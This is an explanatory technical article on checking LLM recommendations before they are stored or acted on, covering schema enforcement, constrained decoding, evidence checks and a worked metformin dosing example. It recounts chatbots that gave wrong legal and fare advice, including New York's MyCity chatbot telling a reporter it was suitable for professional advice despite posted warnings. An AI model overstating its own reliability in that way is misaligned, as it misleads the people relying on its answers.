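# Validating LLM-generated recommendations before they are stored or acted on

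## What can be checked in a model-generated recommendation

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to produce more text, and companies, hospitals and public bodies now use LLMs to produce advice. A clinic's software sends a patient's chart to a model and gets back a proposed change of medicine. A bank's software gets back a choice of credit card, with reasons. The software may then save the advice, show it to a professional or carry it out. Because a model's output reads fluently whether or not it is well supported, developers add checks before the output is used.

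A model's advice is usually passed on as a *recommendation record*, a structured output containing a proposed action, the reasons for it, the evidence cited and often a figure for the model's confidence. A *validator* decides whether the record can be stored or acted on. It can be a short program, a second model or a human reviewer, such as a nurse.

### Two incidents

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that someone who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew at the ordinary price, applied for the refund and did not get it.

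In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but the tribunal said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of software the chatbot was, so the case is not evidence about LLMs in particular. But a fairly modest check could have caught the error, because the page that contradicted the chatbot's answer was one click away from it.

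In October 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot, a language model running on Microsoft's AI service, to give business owners information from more than 2,000 city web pages. The Markup's *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported answers stating that employers could take workers' tips and that landlords could discriminate by tenants' source of income. Another answer stated that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits. Days later, Offenhartz reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024) that the city had chosen to leave the tool online.

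The city added warnings instead. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the page now asked visitors to double-check every answer and not to treat any of them as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot if it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The reporters also tried a tenant lawyer's posted question about withholding rent when a landlord makes no repairs, entering it twice in his exact words. Both answers differed drastically from the flat "no" he had received, and the reporters suspected that the system was changing. Whether or not it was, testing the chatbot one week did not reliably predict its answers the next, which is a reason to check each output as well as the system that produces it.

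The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called New York City's chatbot, launched by the previous administration, "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. For more than two years, the only people checking the chatbot's answers had been visitors, who had come to the site because they did not know the rules.

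### An illustrative record

The record below is invented. A patient with type 2 diabetes takes 1,000 mg a day of metformin, a common drug for lowering blood sugar. A model has processed the patient's chart and returned this:

```json
{
  "action": "increase_dose",
  "drug": "metformin",
  "current_mg_per_day": 1000,
  "proposed_mg_per_day": 1500,
  "reason": "Latest HbA1c is 8.2%",
  "evidence": ["lab_14"],
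  "confidence": 0.92
}
```

HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, and 8.2% is higher than most doctors would want. Lab result 14 in the chart does show that value. Lab result 15, which the record does not mention, shows an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) of 27. eGFR measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

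The official US labelling, for example Cardinal Health's *Metformin Hydrochloride Tablets* (2025), contraindicates metformin at an eGFR below 30 and directs doctors to stop it if a patient's eGFR falls below 30 during treatment. This is because metformin raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a potentially deadly build-up of lactic acid in the blood, in some patients with poor kidney function (FDA, 2016). The error in the record is therefore larger than 500 mg, since under the label this patient should stop taking the drug altogether.

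### Six questions for a validator

A schema check tests whether a record is well formed, meaning that it has the required fields, with the right types and permitted values. The metformin record has every field, and its confidence is between 0 and 1. If the developer used constrained decoding, which blocks output that would break the schema during generation, the record was very unlikely to fail. Passing the check doesn't show that the values are true.

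*Does the evidence exist?* Models sometimes invent identifiers, so a program looks up `lab_14` in the chart. It is there.

One check is whether the evidence supports the claim. The claim is that the latest HbA1c is 8.2%, and lab 14 shows 8.2%. This is *grounding*, which means that the evidence the system received supports the claim. It differs from *factual correctness*, which is agreement with the world. If the laboratory had swapped two blood samples, the claim would be grounded but false. An *unsupported claim* is one that the supplied evidence does not establish, whether or not it is true. If the model had added that the patient takes the tablets with breakfast, that claim would be unsupported because the chart has no such entry. A *contradiction* is an unsupported claim that the evidence shows to be false. For example, a statement that the patient's kidneys are healthy would contradict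 lab 15.

Code is enough to compare two numbers. To check looser prose, developers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to assess another model's output. Judges also make errors. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a judge choosing between pairs of explanations picked the first one in 83% of calls. A judge's verdict also depends on what it receives. If it gets only the metformin record and lab 14, nothing in its input counts against approval. Adding the label may not help if the search that supplies the judge's input returns only the passage on adult dosage. That passage contains the instruction to raise the dose in steps of 500 mg based on blood sugar control and tolerability, but the rule about kidneys is two subsections later.

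*Is the model sure?* The stated confidence of 0.92 would clear a threshold of 0.9, but it is informative only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 92% of the recommendations given 0.92 turn out to be right. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a paper arguing against letting LLMs make clinical decisions alone, holds that the useful confidence in triage is confidence that someone has sufficiently excluded the dangerous alternatives. A system can't provide that if its certainty doesn't change when information is missing. The 0.92 may be a fair estimate that this patient's blood sugar needs more treatment without reflecting anything about the patient's kidneys.

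That makes four passes. The record is well formed, cites a real result, reports it accurately and comes with high confidence.

*Is the action safe?* The recommendation fails this simple check because 27 is less than 30. To run the check, the program has to fetch the 27 from the chart, since it is not in the record, and someone has to have written the rule beforehand.

A recommendation can also be checked for missing content. Here, the evidence omits lab 15 and the advice omits the instruction to stop the drug. The second is an error of omission, a failure to recommend something needed, and it is harder to test for because the output contains no sentence to examine.

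The first four checks can run on the record and the items it cites. The model selected those items, so a validator that runs only these checks can't tell whether the model left out something relevant. The last two checks need the rest of the chart, a rule, or a person who knows what should be there.

Better evidence in the prompt can make errors much rarer, but it may not remove the need for a safety check. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 questions, with and without evidence. Clean, curated evidence raised accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Dangerously overconfident answers fell from 8.0% to 1.6%. The study treats clean evidence as an upper bound that no real deployment can count on. If the high-risk rates are shares of all answers, a little under half of the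 wrong answers were high-risk in both conditions, so the mistakes that remained were about as serious as before.

### Why advice is not true or false

"Latest HbA1c is 8.2%" is a factual claim that can be checked against the patient's chart. "Increase the dose" is an instruction, which may be wise or reckless but can't be verified by comparing it with a lab result.

Fact-checking systems mostly leave instructions out. Many of them split a text into small claims and check each one against evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, define a fact as something that can be objectively verified as true or false. Their system, Claimify, labels a sentence without such content "No verifiable claims" and excludes it from the later stages. If only part of a sentence is verifiable, Claimify rewrites the sentence to keep that part.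 *VERISCORE* (2024) likewise ignores advice when it extracts claims. This is sensible for a tool that measures factual accuracy, but from "HbA1c is 8.2%, so raise the metformin" it would keep the test result and discard the instruction, which is the part that can hurt someone. The system could then accurately report that the evidence supports 100% of the extracted claims without having checked whether the dose should be raised.

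*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compares statements about a patient with the patient's own record. When the researchers split real hospital notes written by doctors into sentences, 19.8% were not valid propositions. Most of these were vague or incomplete, but some were orders for a plan of care, which neither the system nor the human annotators could mark as supported or unsupported. Having an LLM rephrase the text as simple claims reduced the invalid share to 0.4%. However, rephrasing can turn "Increase metformin" into "The plan is to increase metformin", a valid proposition that the chart may well confirm even if the increase is unwise.

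The recommendation could also be phrased as a claim, such as "A higher dose is advisable for this patient". To decide whether it is true, a validator needs the facts of the case and a standard for what is advisable, which the chart doesn't supply. Such standards vary by country and change over time, so a rule in a validator needs a jurisdiction and a date. sanofi-aventis Canada's *GLUCOPHAGE (Metformin hydrochloride Tablets)* (2026), the Canadian labelling for a brand of metformin, contraindicates the drug in renal impairment generally, with a creatinine clearance (a related measure of kidney function) below 60 as one example. A patient with an eGFR and a creatinine clearance of 50 would pass the American rule and fail the Canadian one. The American rule changed in 2016, when the FDA widened metformin's use in patients with reduced kidney function and replaced blood creatinine with eGFR as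 the measure.

The two labels also differ on missing tests. The Canadian label contraindicates the drug when kidney function is unknown, while under the American one, doctors should assess it before treatment and periodically afterwards. Software can easily mishandle a missing result. In SQL, the usual database query language, a search for patients with an eGFR below 30 skips everyone whose eGFR field is empty, so a safety check written that way would clear untested patients.

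When no rule exists for checking a recommendation, someone has to judge it. Two competent doctors may agree on every number in the chart and still disagree about the dose, and a validator that reports only "supported" or "unsupported" cannot record that disagreement.

### What happens when a check fails

A validator can pass a bad record, which is a *false acceptance*, or block a good one, which is a *false rejection*. Gupta's checker, built for explanations of credit card choices, rejected numbers written as 2400.0 where the evidence had 2400.00. The harm from each kind of error depends on the use. Blocking a sound dose increase delays treatment, perhaps by a day, while passing the metformin record could kill the patient.

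The strictest response to a failed check is to reject the whole record, which suits a broken schema or a forbidden action such as metformin at an eGFR of 27. The alternative is a repair pass, in which the model receives the validator's errors and revises its output. A repair pass can only fix errors that a validator reports, so the first four checks alone would never send the metformin record to repair. If a kidney rule is in place, the error message can name the rule and the eGFR value, which the model can use to revise the record. The revised record needs to go through all the checks again, because a revision can introduce new errors.

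Gupta's system allows one repair pass and then drops any claim that still fails. This works for a list of independent facts, but it is riskier when the claims qualify one another. Suppose the metformin record had included a second reason, "eGFR is 27.0, check kidneys first", which failed an exact-match test because the chart has 27. Dropping that reason would leave the dose increase in the record without its only warning.

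A system can also fall back to something weaker than a recommendation. HOMEPOT's *Trust & Validation Gates* (2026), which documents a tool for diagnosing device faults, describes three such modes. If the data feed is unsound, the tool may report only raw status. If the readings are stale or incomplete, it may analyse them under a limited-trust label. If the material assembled for the model is malformed, it may give only cautious summaries that recommend no action. These gates check the data before the model writes anything and do not examine its answer. The modes' trust-score ceilings (0, 0.5 and 0.75) are initial defaults that the developers have yet to calibrate on real use. For the metformin patient, a cautious summary might report both lab results and propose nothing, which would be much more useful than the original record.

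Finally, the system can hold the record for a person to review. How much this helps depends on what that person sees. A doctor who sees the whole chart has a fair chance of noticing the 27, but one who sees only the proposed dose, lab 14 and "0.92" is in the same position as the judge described earlier.

### Storing and acting

A saved recommendation can mislead later readers of the record, which are increasingly other models, even if nobody acts on it when it is saved. VeriFact, for example, has to take something as given in order to check anything, and it uses sentences from the patient's record. Chung and colleagues call these sentences facts because they represent "known truths" about the patient. If a clinic files the metformin advice as an ordinary note, the system will count the first model's mistake as support for a later summary stating that the patient needed a higher dose. Models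 also don't reliably catch false entries. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites tests in which prompts contained an invented lab value, physical sign or diagnosis, and models built their reasoning on it in 50% to 82% of cases. A stored recommendation should at least be labeled as a model's proposal, so that later checks can leave it out of the evidence.

A validator that is good enough to let a record into a doctor's queue may be far from good enough to let the same record change a prescription. A clinic can correct a stored error if someone finds it, but it may not be able to undo an action. Moffatt could not return the flights, though money covered most of the loss. The boxed warning on the American metformin label lists deaths from lactic acidosis and describes its onset as often subtle, with ordinary symptoms such as malaise and abdominal pain. A patient on the higher dose might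 therefore be seriously ill before anyone thought to look at lab 15.

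## Enforcing a JSON schema: valid records with wrong values

The metformin record had every required field, but its recommendation violated the American label. Most software checks a record's form first because the check takes little compute and because the code that stores or acts on the record will break if a field is missing.

JSON is a text format for data, made up of named fields and their values. *JSON Schema* is a language for describing which JSON is acceptable. A schema for the metformin record might look like this:

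```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["action", "drug", "proposed_mg_per_day", "evidence"],
  "properties": {
    "action": {"enum": ["increase_dose", "keep_dose", "stop_drug"]},
    "drug": {"type": "string"},
    "proposed_mg_per_day": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 2500},
    "evidence": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 1}
  }
}
```

The keyword `required` lists the fields that must be present. `type` requires the dose to be a whole number, so the string "1500 mg" fails. `enum` lists the allowed values, and `minimum` and `maximum` set a range, so a dose of 15,000 fails too. The record's other fields, such as `confidence`, pass because JSON Schema allows extra fields unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false.

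A dose of 1,500 mg passes validation. A developer could add a conditional rule, for example that `action` must be `stop_drug` if `egfr` is below 30. But a schema checks only the record, so the rule would use the eGFR the model wrote, which may not be the 27 in the chart.

### Three ways to get a valid record

The simplest method is to put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. Strong models nearly always manage this on modest schemas. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models this way. On 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the schema 99.97% of the time, while its much smaller GPT-OSS-20B managed 85.8%. Long schemas are harder to follow. In *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper et al., 2025), a model with one billion parameters followed 90% of schemas for simple function calls but only 13% of schemas with 100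 to 500 fields.

A program can also parse and validate the output, then send any errors back to the model to repair. Each retry requires another model call. Retrying without including the errors may achieve little, because a model tends to repeat its formatting mistakes. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found that small models repeated theirs across different sampling settings.

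Constrained decoding prevents formatting mistakes instead of catching them afterwards. It needs access to the generation process, so a developer either runs the model with a tool that supports it or relies on the provider to apply it.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

An LLM writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it then picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes between these two steps.

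Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar that it can follow as the text grows. Some tools, such as the open-source Outlines, use a *finite automaton*, which *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) defines as a set of states with labelled transitions between them. A text is acceptable if its tokens lead from the starting state to an accepting one. After `"action": "`, for instance, the only transitions are those labelled with tokens that begin one of the three permitted actions. Two other open-source tools, XGrammar and Guidance, use context-free grammars, which can also track brackets nested to any depth.

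Then, for every token, the software looks up which tokens are legal in the current state, sets the probability of all the others to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, picks one and moves to the next state. The token that ends the text is legal only when the record is complete. In slightly simplified form, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as:

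$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s_{<t}$ is the text so far and $V_C$ is the set of legal tokens. The bold 1 equals 1 for a legal token and 0 for an illegal one. $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to legal tokens before masking.

Suppose that the model has written `"action": "` and is considering three tokens:

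| Next token | Model's probability | Legal? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refer` | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| `increase` | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |
| `stop` | 0.10 | yes | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |

The model's most probable option was to refer the patient to a kidney specialist, which is not on the schema's list. With that option excluded, the probability of choosing `increase_dose` rises from 30% to 75%. If the software picks it, the clinic's database will contain `increase_dose` and no record that a referral was more probable.

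The mask also checks only one token ahead. Suppose the model generates `increase` as the start of `increase_monitoring`, which the schema doesn't allow. That token is legal because `increase_dose` begins the same way. But `_dose` is then the only legal continuation, so it gets a probability of 1 even if the model had given it almost none. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, credits Park and colleagues (2024) with identifying the general problem, which is that the output obeys the grammar but the relative probabilities of different outputs no longer match the model's own.

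All this assumes that the model generates text from left to right. Diffusion language models, a newer type, fill in several positions at once. Dang and Ermon point out that "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but a model that chooses each position separately can produce "..", which is invalid. These models therefore need a method that considers the whole sequence.

The effect of constraints on generation speed depends heavily on the tool. Geng and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per token for an eight-billion-parameter model without constraints. Outlines raised this to 30 milliseconds and took another 3.5 seconds to compile a typical function-call schema. Guidance lowered it to 6 milliseconds because it inserts text that the grammar has already determined, such as field names, without running the model. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar compiled schemas in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed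 generation by less than 4%, while Outlines took between 2.0 and 4.9 seconds per schema on average and 19.5 seconds at worst. A system that reuses one schema can compile it once and keep the result, so speed is rarely a good reason to avoid constraints.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A mask ensures that the text so far could still become a valid record, but it can't make the model finish. If the output reaches its length limit halfway through a field, the JSON is broken. Nguyen and colleagues had models write their reasoning inside a JSON record with a cap on its length. Even with the format enforced, 6.2% of the outputs from one 27-billion-parameter model did not parse, probably because they reached the limit before the record was complete.

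Hosted services can also return a refusal instead of a record, for example when a safety filter blocks a question about overdoses. Software that expects a record has to recognise both refusals and truncated records. Refusals are easier to notice, because a crude repair program might close the brackets on a truncated list of warnings and save it as complete.

Tools also support only part of JSON Schema. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub and the Washington Post and tested six constrained-decoding systems on them. The table gives the percentage of schemas that each system accepted and then produced valid output for.

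| System | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema in prompt only | 90 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 69 | 41 |
| Llama.cpp | 95 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | under 1 | under 1 |

The first five rows use a single one-billion-parameter model and the last two use the companies' own models, so the groups aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's low figures come almost entirely from schemas that its service rejected. When the service accepted a schema, the output complied at least 92% of the time in these three collections.

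A rejected schema is a nuisance, but the developer gets an error message and can simplify the schema. It is more dangerous when a tool accepts a keyword and then doesn't enforce it. The researchers also ran the four open-source tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar reported compilation errors in only 3 categories but allowed some invalid output in 38. Guidance reported errors in 25 and allowed invalid output in one. (The benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's own repository, which is worth knowing when Guidance comes out on top, although other people wrote the test suite.)

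If a tool ignored `maximum` in the metformin schema, it could return a dose of 15,000 mg in output it guarantees to match the schema. Running an ordinary validator on the finished record as well would catch the error and takes almost no time. These figures date from early 2025 and do not cover Anthropic. Providers change which keywords they enforce, so developers need to check each keyword against the provider's current documentation, and preferably test it with a prompt that asks for a forbidden value.

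### When a field has to contain something

Suppose the clinic adds a required integer field, `egfr`, so that the kidney rule has a number to work with. Some patients have never had the test, but the schema has no way to record a missing value. The mask removes `null` and "unknown" because neither is an integer, so the model writes a made-up number, such as 85, that looks the same as a measured one.

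Putting the same schema in the prompt also pressures the model to fill in a value, but without enforcement the model can still break the format and write "not available". Someone can then see from the failed validation that the value is missing, a signal that enforcement removes.

Chavan found a mild case of a schema forcing a model to produce filler. One task required a web search and an email. With the schema enforced, a one-billion-parameter model made both calls, included every required parameter and got full marks, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." On the same task, an even smaller model left out the email, which the schema allowed because it required only one call. Raising the minimum to two would have produced a second call, but not necessarily a useful one.

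A schema can allow the model to give no answer. Declaring the field as `"type": ["integer", "null"]` allows it to be null, and keeping it in the `required` list means the model has to write `null` rather than skip the field. Similarly, adding `insufficient_evidence` to the list of actions lets the model decline to recommend one. In the three-token example, some of the 0.60 might have gone to that option.

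But small models don't always decline when they should. Lee studied a choice with the same structure, in which a model picks one of ten software tools or answers `None`. The list included a suitable tool for 200 requests and lacked one for another 200. When Qwen3-0.6B could answer freely in English, it correctly declined 65.0% of the requests that had no suitable tool. When the mask restricted it to the ten names and `None`, this fell to 35.5%. Across three models and two languages, correct refusals fell clearly in four of the six combinations and rose clearly in none. But when a suitable tool was available, the restriction improved the choice in all six. The restriction seems to have pushed the models towards acting, which in an advice system would mean more recommendations for patients who should get none. In the largest of these models, which had four billion parameters, correct refusals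 fell by 8.8 points in English and showed no clear change in Korean, so the effect may be small in the models that most hospitals would use.

Lee also tested stopping the answer after one line without a mask. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered correct refusals by 20.0 points, and adding the mask raised them by 19.5. A test that compared only free and constrained output would have shown almost no effect. In an exploratory analysis, the harm to individual answers stayed flat until the mask removed about 48% of the model's probability, then rose steeply. The mask in the metformin example removes 60%. A system with access to the token probabilities could log this percentage and send records with high values to a person for review.

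Application code has to handle the rest, including `null` values. In JavaScript, `null < 30` is true because `null` is converted to zero, so a rule that stops metformin when eGFR is below 30 would also stop it for every untested patient unless it checks for `null`. A better design has the software copy the eGFR from the chart into the record, so the model has no opportunity to invent it. The code also has to look up cited results such as `lab_14` and apply a rule for using `confidence`, because a schema can check only the form of these fields.

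### How often valid records are wrong

The *Structured Output Benchmark* measures this directly. Each item has a source text, a question, a schema and a reference answer. Singh and colleagues used 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, 209 documents that software had converted from page images to text, and 115 meeting transcripts. The models received only text, so the results do not measure how well they process images or speech.

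| Source | Average length in tokens | Best exact value accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 919 | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 |
| Image transcripts | 527 | 67.2% | Gemma-4-31B |
| Meeting transcripts | 7,373 | 23.7% | Gemini-2.5-Flash |

Across all three sources, 99.3% of GPT-5.4's records matched the schema, but only 46.9% of its records from the first two sources were correct in every field. Both figures give more weight to complicated schemas. Staff at a company whose dashboard showed only the schema match rate would have no reason to suspect that so many records contained errors.

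Some of the gap comes from the very strict scoring. The program splits each record into values and compares each one with the reference. In the paper's worked example, the reference describes the film director Hal Ashby as "American" and the model writes "United States". That value scores zero, so the record gets two out of three and doesn't count as fully correct. List items are compared by position, so if a model leaves out the first item, every later item moves up one place and is compared with the wrong reference value. A record that fails the schema scores zero for all its values.

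Some of the errors are wrong values, and others are correct values worded differently. In one meeting, the participants gave the target market as people aged 15 to 35 and a model wrote 25 to 35, which no schema could catch. In another, a model wrote "First of December" where the reference had "December 1st". The paper does not report how many errors are of each kind. With a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words, the best result on meetings is 46.4% instead of 23.7%.

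Free text makes the strictest figures especially hard to interpret. The published schema for the Hal Ashby question requires a field called `reasoning`, and a model is very unlikely to match the reference explanation word for word. One meeting question asks for action items, with "Write baseline for prototype" as a reference. A model that wrote "Prepare a baseline for the prototype" would get no credit for that value. So the figures don't show that three quarters of what models extract from meetings is false. The result on Wikipedia passages is more informative, but the 17% of values that the best model missed still include an unknown number of harmless rewordings.

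JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, entered its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. That ranking is hardly suspicious, but the company sells structured extraction and benefits from the message that valid JSON isn't enough. A less obvious problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted answers that people then accepted or edited. This may have helped the model where exact wording counts, and it came first on meetings. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning where they could, and newer models have come out since, so current systems may well do better.

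The main results all come from putting the schema in the prompt. To test whether enforcement would change them, Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting test on three models with the provider's schema enforcement switched on. Their accuracy figures count failed records as zero. The last column shows accuracy divided by the pass rate, which approximates the accuracy among records that passed.

| Model | Pass rate, prompt only → enforced | Value accuracy | Accuracy among passing records |
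|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Enforcement changed how many records passed but had almost no effect on the accuracy of those that did. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell by about seven transcripts, which is strange, and the paper doesn't explain it. If a tool fully supports a schema, a finished output can't violate it, so the failures must come from something the mask doesn't control, such as outputs that hit the 2,048-token limit, or from keywords that the provider didn't enforce. With 115 transcripts and three models, the results are a good reason to doubt claims of "guaranteed" compliance, but weak evidence about any particular provider.

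### Whether constraints harm reasoning

Enforcing a schema might also make the values worse. The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, a 2024 paper by Tam and colleagues. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, it found that models reason less accurately inside a JSON record than in free text. Kurt, writing for the company dottxt, replied that the drop came from poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Switching from free text to JSON also changes the instructions, the space for working and the way the answer is extracted, so the comparison can show that all the changes together reduce accuracy, but not that the mask that enforces the schema is responsible.

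In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) compared asking models for JSON with enforcing a schema. Three models with under two billion parameters each attempted 1,000 small problems, such as two-step arithmetic. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

The arithmetic problems suggest why. When asked for JSON, the models answered correctly 32.2% of the time, but only 3.3% of their outputs were both correct and valid. About nine in ten correct answers were therefore in outputs that broke the schema, perhaps because the models had written out their working. When the schema was enforced, it left room only for an answer, and accuracy fell to 5.3%.

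For a program that discards invalid records, enforcing the schema made little difference to the share of usable right answers, which fell from 12.0% to 11.0% across all the problems. But the share of outputs that were valid and wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, because enforcement let through many wrong answers that bad formatting had been blocking. The 88.9% is the most important number in the study for a validator, because all of those outputs would be wrongly accepted if the schema were the only check.

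In one of Ray's tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn meeting requests into calendar records. When asked for JSON, it got 91.5% of 200 requests right. With the schema enforced, it got 48.0% right, and nearly all the failures were wrong durations. In one case, it booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes. The schema accepted 180 because it required only a whole number of at least 1.

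It is hard to see how a mask alone could do this, because all the prompt-only records were already valid. If the software always picks the most probable token, and the mask allows that token at every step, the output stays the same. Something else must have differed. The tool may have enforced a narrower format than the schema, such as a fixed order of fields, or the software may have sampled at random. The prompts may also have differed. In the template in Ray's appendix, field names such as `duration_minutes` appear only as placeholders, which the software replaces with values before the model sees the prompt. Yet all 200 prompt-only records used the required names, so the model probably had more instructions than the template shows. The calendar result shows that switching on enforcement in a real system can do serious damage that a validity check will miss, but it doesn't show that masking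 caused the damage.

By contrast, Chavan's September 2026 study found that enforcement improved content accuracy in four of five models. The models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and each attempted 14 tasks. Enforcement brought all five to 100% validity. With XGrammar, the one-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 98.6%. The gains came from fixing problems such as a price written as the text "$4.98" instead of a number. Each model did each task only once per condition, so a single task could change a score by seven points. Most of the tasks involved copying or formatting information and required little reasoning, so the study is good evidence that constraints repair formatting but weak evidence about how they affect reasoning.

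Nguyen and colleagues, in October 2026, isolated the mask. They kept the prompt and the required format the same and switched only the enforcement on or off, using eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They also give a short proof. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, and suppose that it is legal and that the reasoning before it is fixed. Its probability under the mask is:

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(Y^*)$$

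Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability. In the metformin example, `stop` is the correct choice and rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the correct answer becomes the most likely one. The wrong option, `increase`, grew by the same factor and is still three times as likely. If the correct answer had been `refer`, or `insufficient_evidence` in a schema without that value, the assumption would fail and the probability of a correct answer would be zero. The proof also doesn't apply when the constraint affects the reasoning.

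The experiments mostly agree with the proof. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned in free text and then wrote a JSON answer, with or without enforcement of the format. When the schema also required exactly four letters, the score rose to 71.0%, because the mask corrected slips such as "aaday" for "aady". When the same model had to reason inside the JSON record, it scored 2.0% even with both constraints on. The large loss for this model therefore came from the format rather than the mask. Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON, so the harm varies between models. *The Format Tax*, another paper from 2026, found a similar pattern, according to Lee, with an average loss of 3.9 points from asking for a format and another 1.6 from enforcing it.

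Some of the gains that Nguyen and colleagues report are inflated. On a set of school maths problems, enforcement took Gemma2-9B from 0% to 86.7%, but this presumably reflects successful parsing rather than better maths. Almost none of the model's unconstrained outputs had parsed, and the parser rejected any JSON inside a code fence (the markers that models often put around code), which many programs strip. The tests also used schemas with one or two fields and questions with a single short answer, so it is unclear how far the result extends to a long clinical record. Even so, the experiments hold the prompt fixed while the mask changes, and together with the figures from *The Format Tax* they make a fairly convincing case that most of the apparent loss comes from the prompt and the format.

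A developer can avoid much of the problem by letting the model reason before the constraint begins. In a smaller study by Ray, with 20 examples per type of task, reasoning first and formatting the answer afterwards gave 40.7% accuracy, compared with 26.8% when the model went straight to the enforced format. Nguyen and colleagues report that using a second model call for the formatting nearly doubles the number of tokens, but switching the constraint on partway through a single response added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests. The order of the fields matters for the same reason. The metformin record has `action` before `reason`, so a model writing from left to right selects a higher dose before it has written anything about why. Putting `reason` first avoids this without adding overhead, provided that the tool generates the fields in the schema's order.

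## Checking cited evidence, names and numbers: a credit card adviser

A schema can require the metformin record to cite a lab result, but other code has to look up that result. VERITYGATE, Gupta's checker for credit card advice, shows how much such code can check when all the evidence is structured data. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best choice under a set of constraints, picks one to three cards based on a person's spending profile. A language model writes the explanation, and VERITYGATE controls which of its claims reach the user. VERITYGATE does not check the choice of cards, for which Gupta relies on an earlier validation of the optimiser against data from 1,000 real households.

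### The evidence graph and the four checks

The program first turns the optimiser's output into an *evidence graph*, a set of facts with links between related ones. A typical graph has 14 to 22 facts, each with an ID and a type. The paper's appendix includes these:

| ID | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `ev_1` | allocation segment | $1,200.00 of dining spending on chase-freedom-flex |
| `ev_2` | category winner | dining: chase-freedom-flex wins, amex-gold is runner-up |
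| `ev_3` | fee break-even | chase-sapphire-preferred: fee $95.00, break-even $1,267.00 |

The program builds a list of allowed names (cards, spending categories and currencies) and a list of allowed numbers from the graph. The number list usually has 80 to 110 entries and always includes 0 to 3.

The model receives the graph and both lists, and returns its explanation as a JSON list of claims. Each claim has a sentence for the user, a type such as "comparison", and three fields in which the model declares the evidence IDs, names and numbers it has used. The checks never read the sentence. They test only the declarations:

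- Every cited evidence ID exists in the graph.
- Every declared name is on the allowed list.
- Every declared number matches an allowed number character for character.
- The claim cites the type of evidence that its own type requires. A comparison has to cite a category winner, for example, and a claim that justifies a fee has to cite a break-even calculation.

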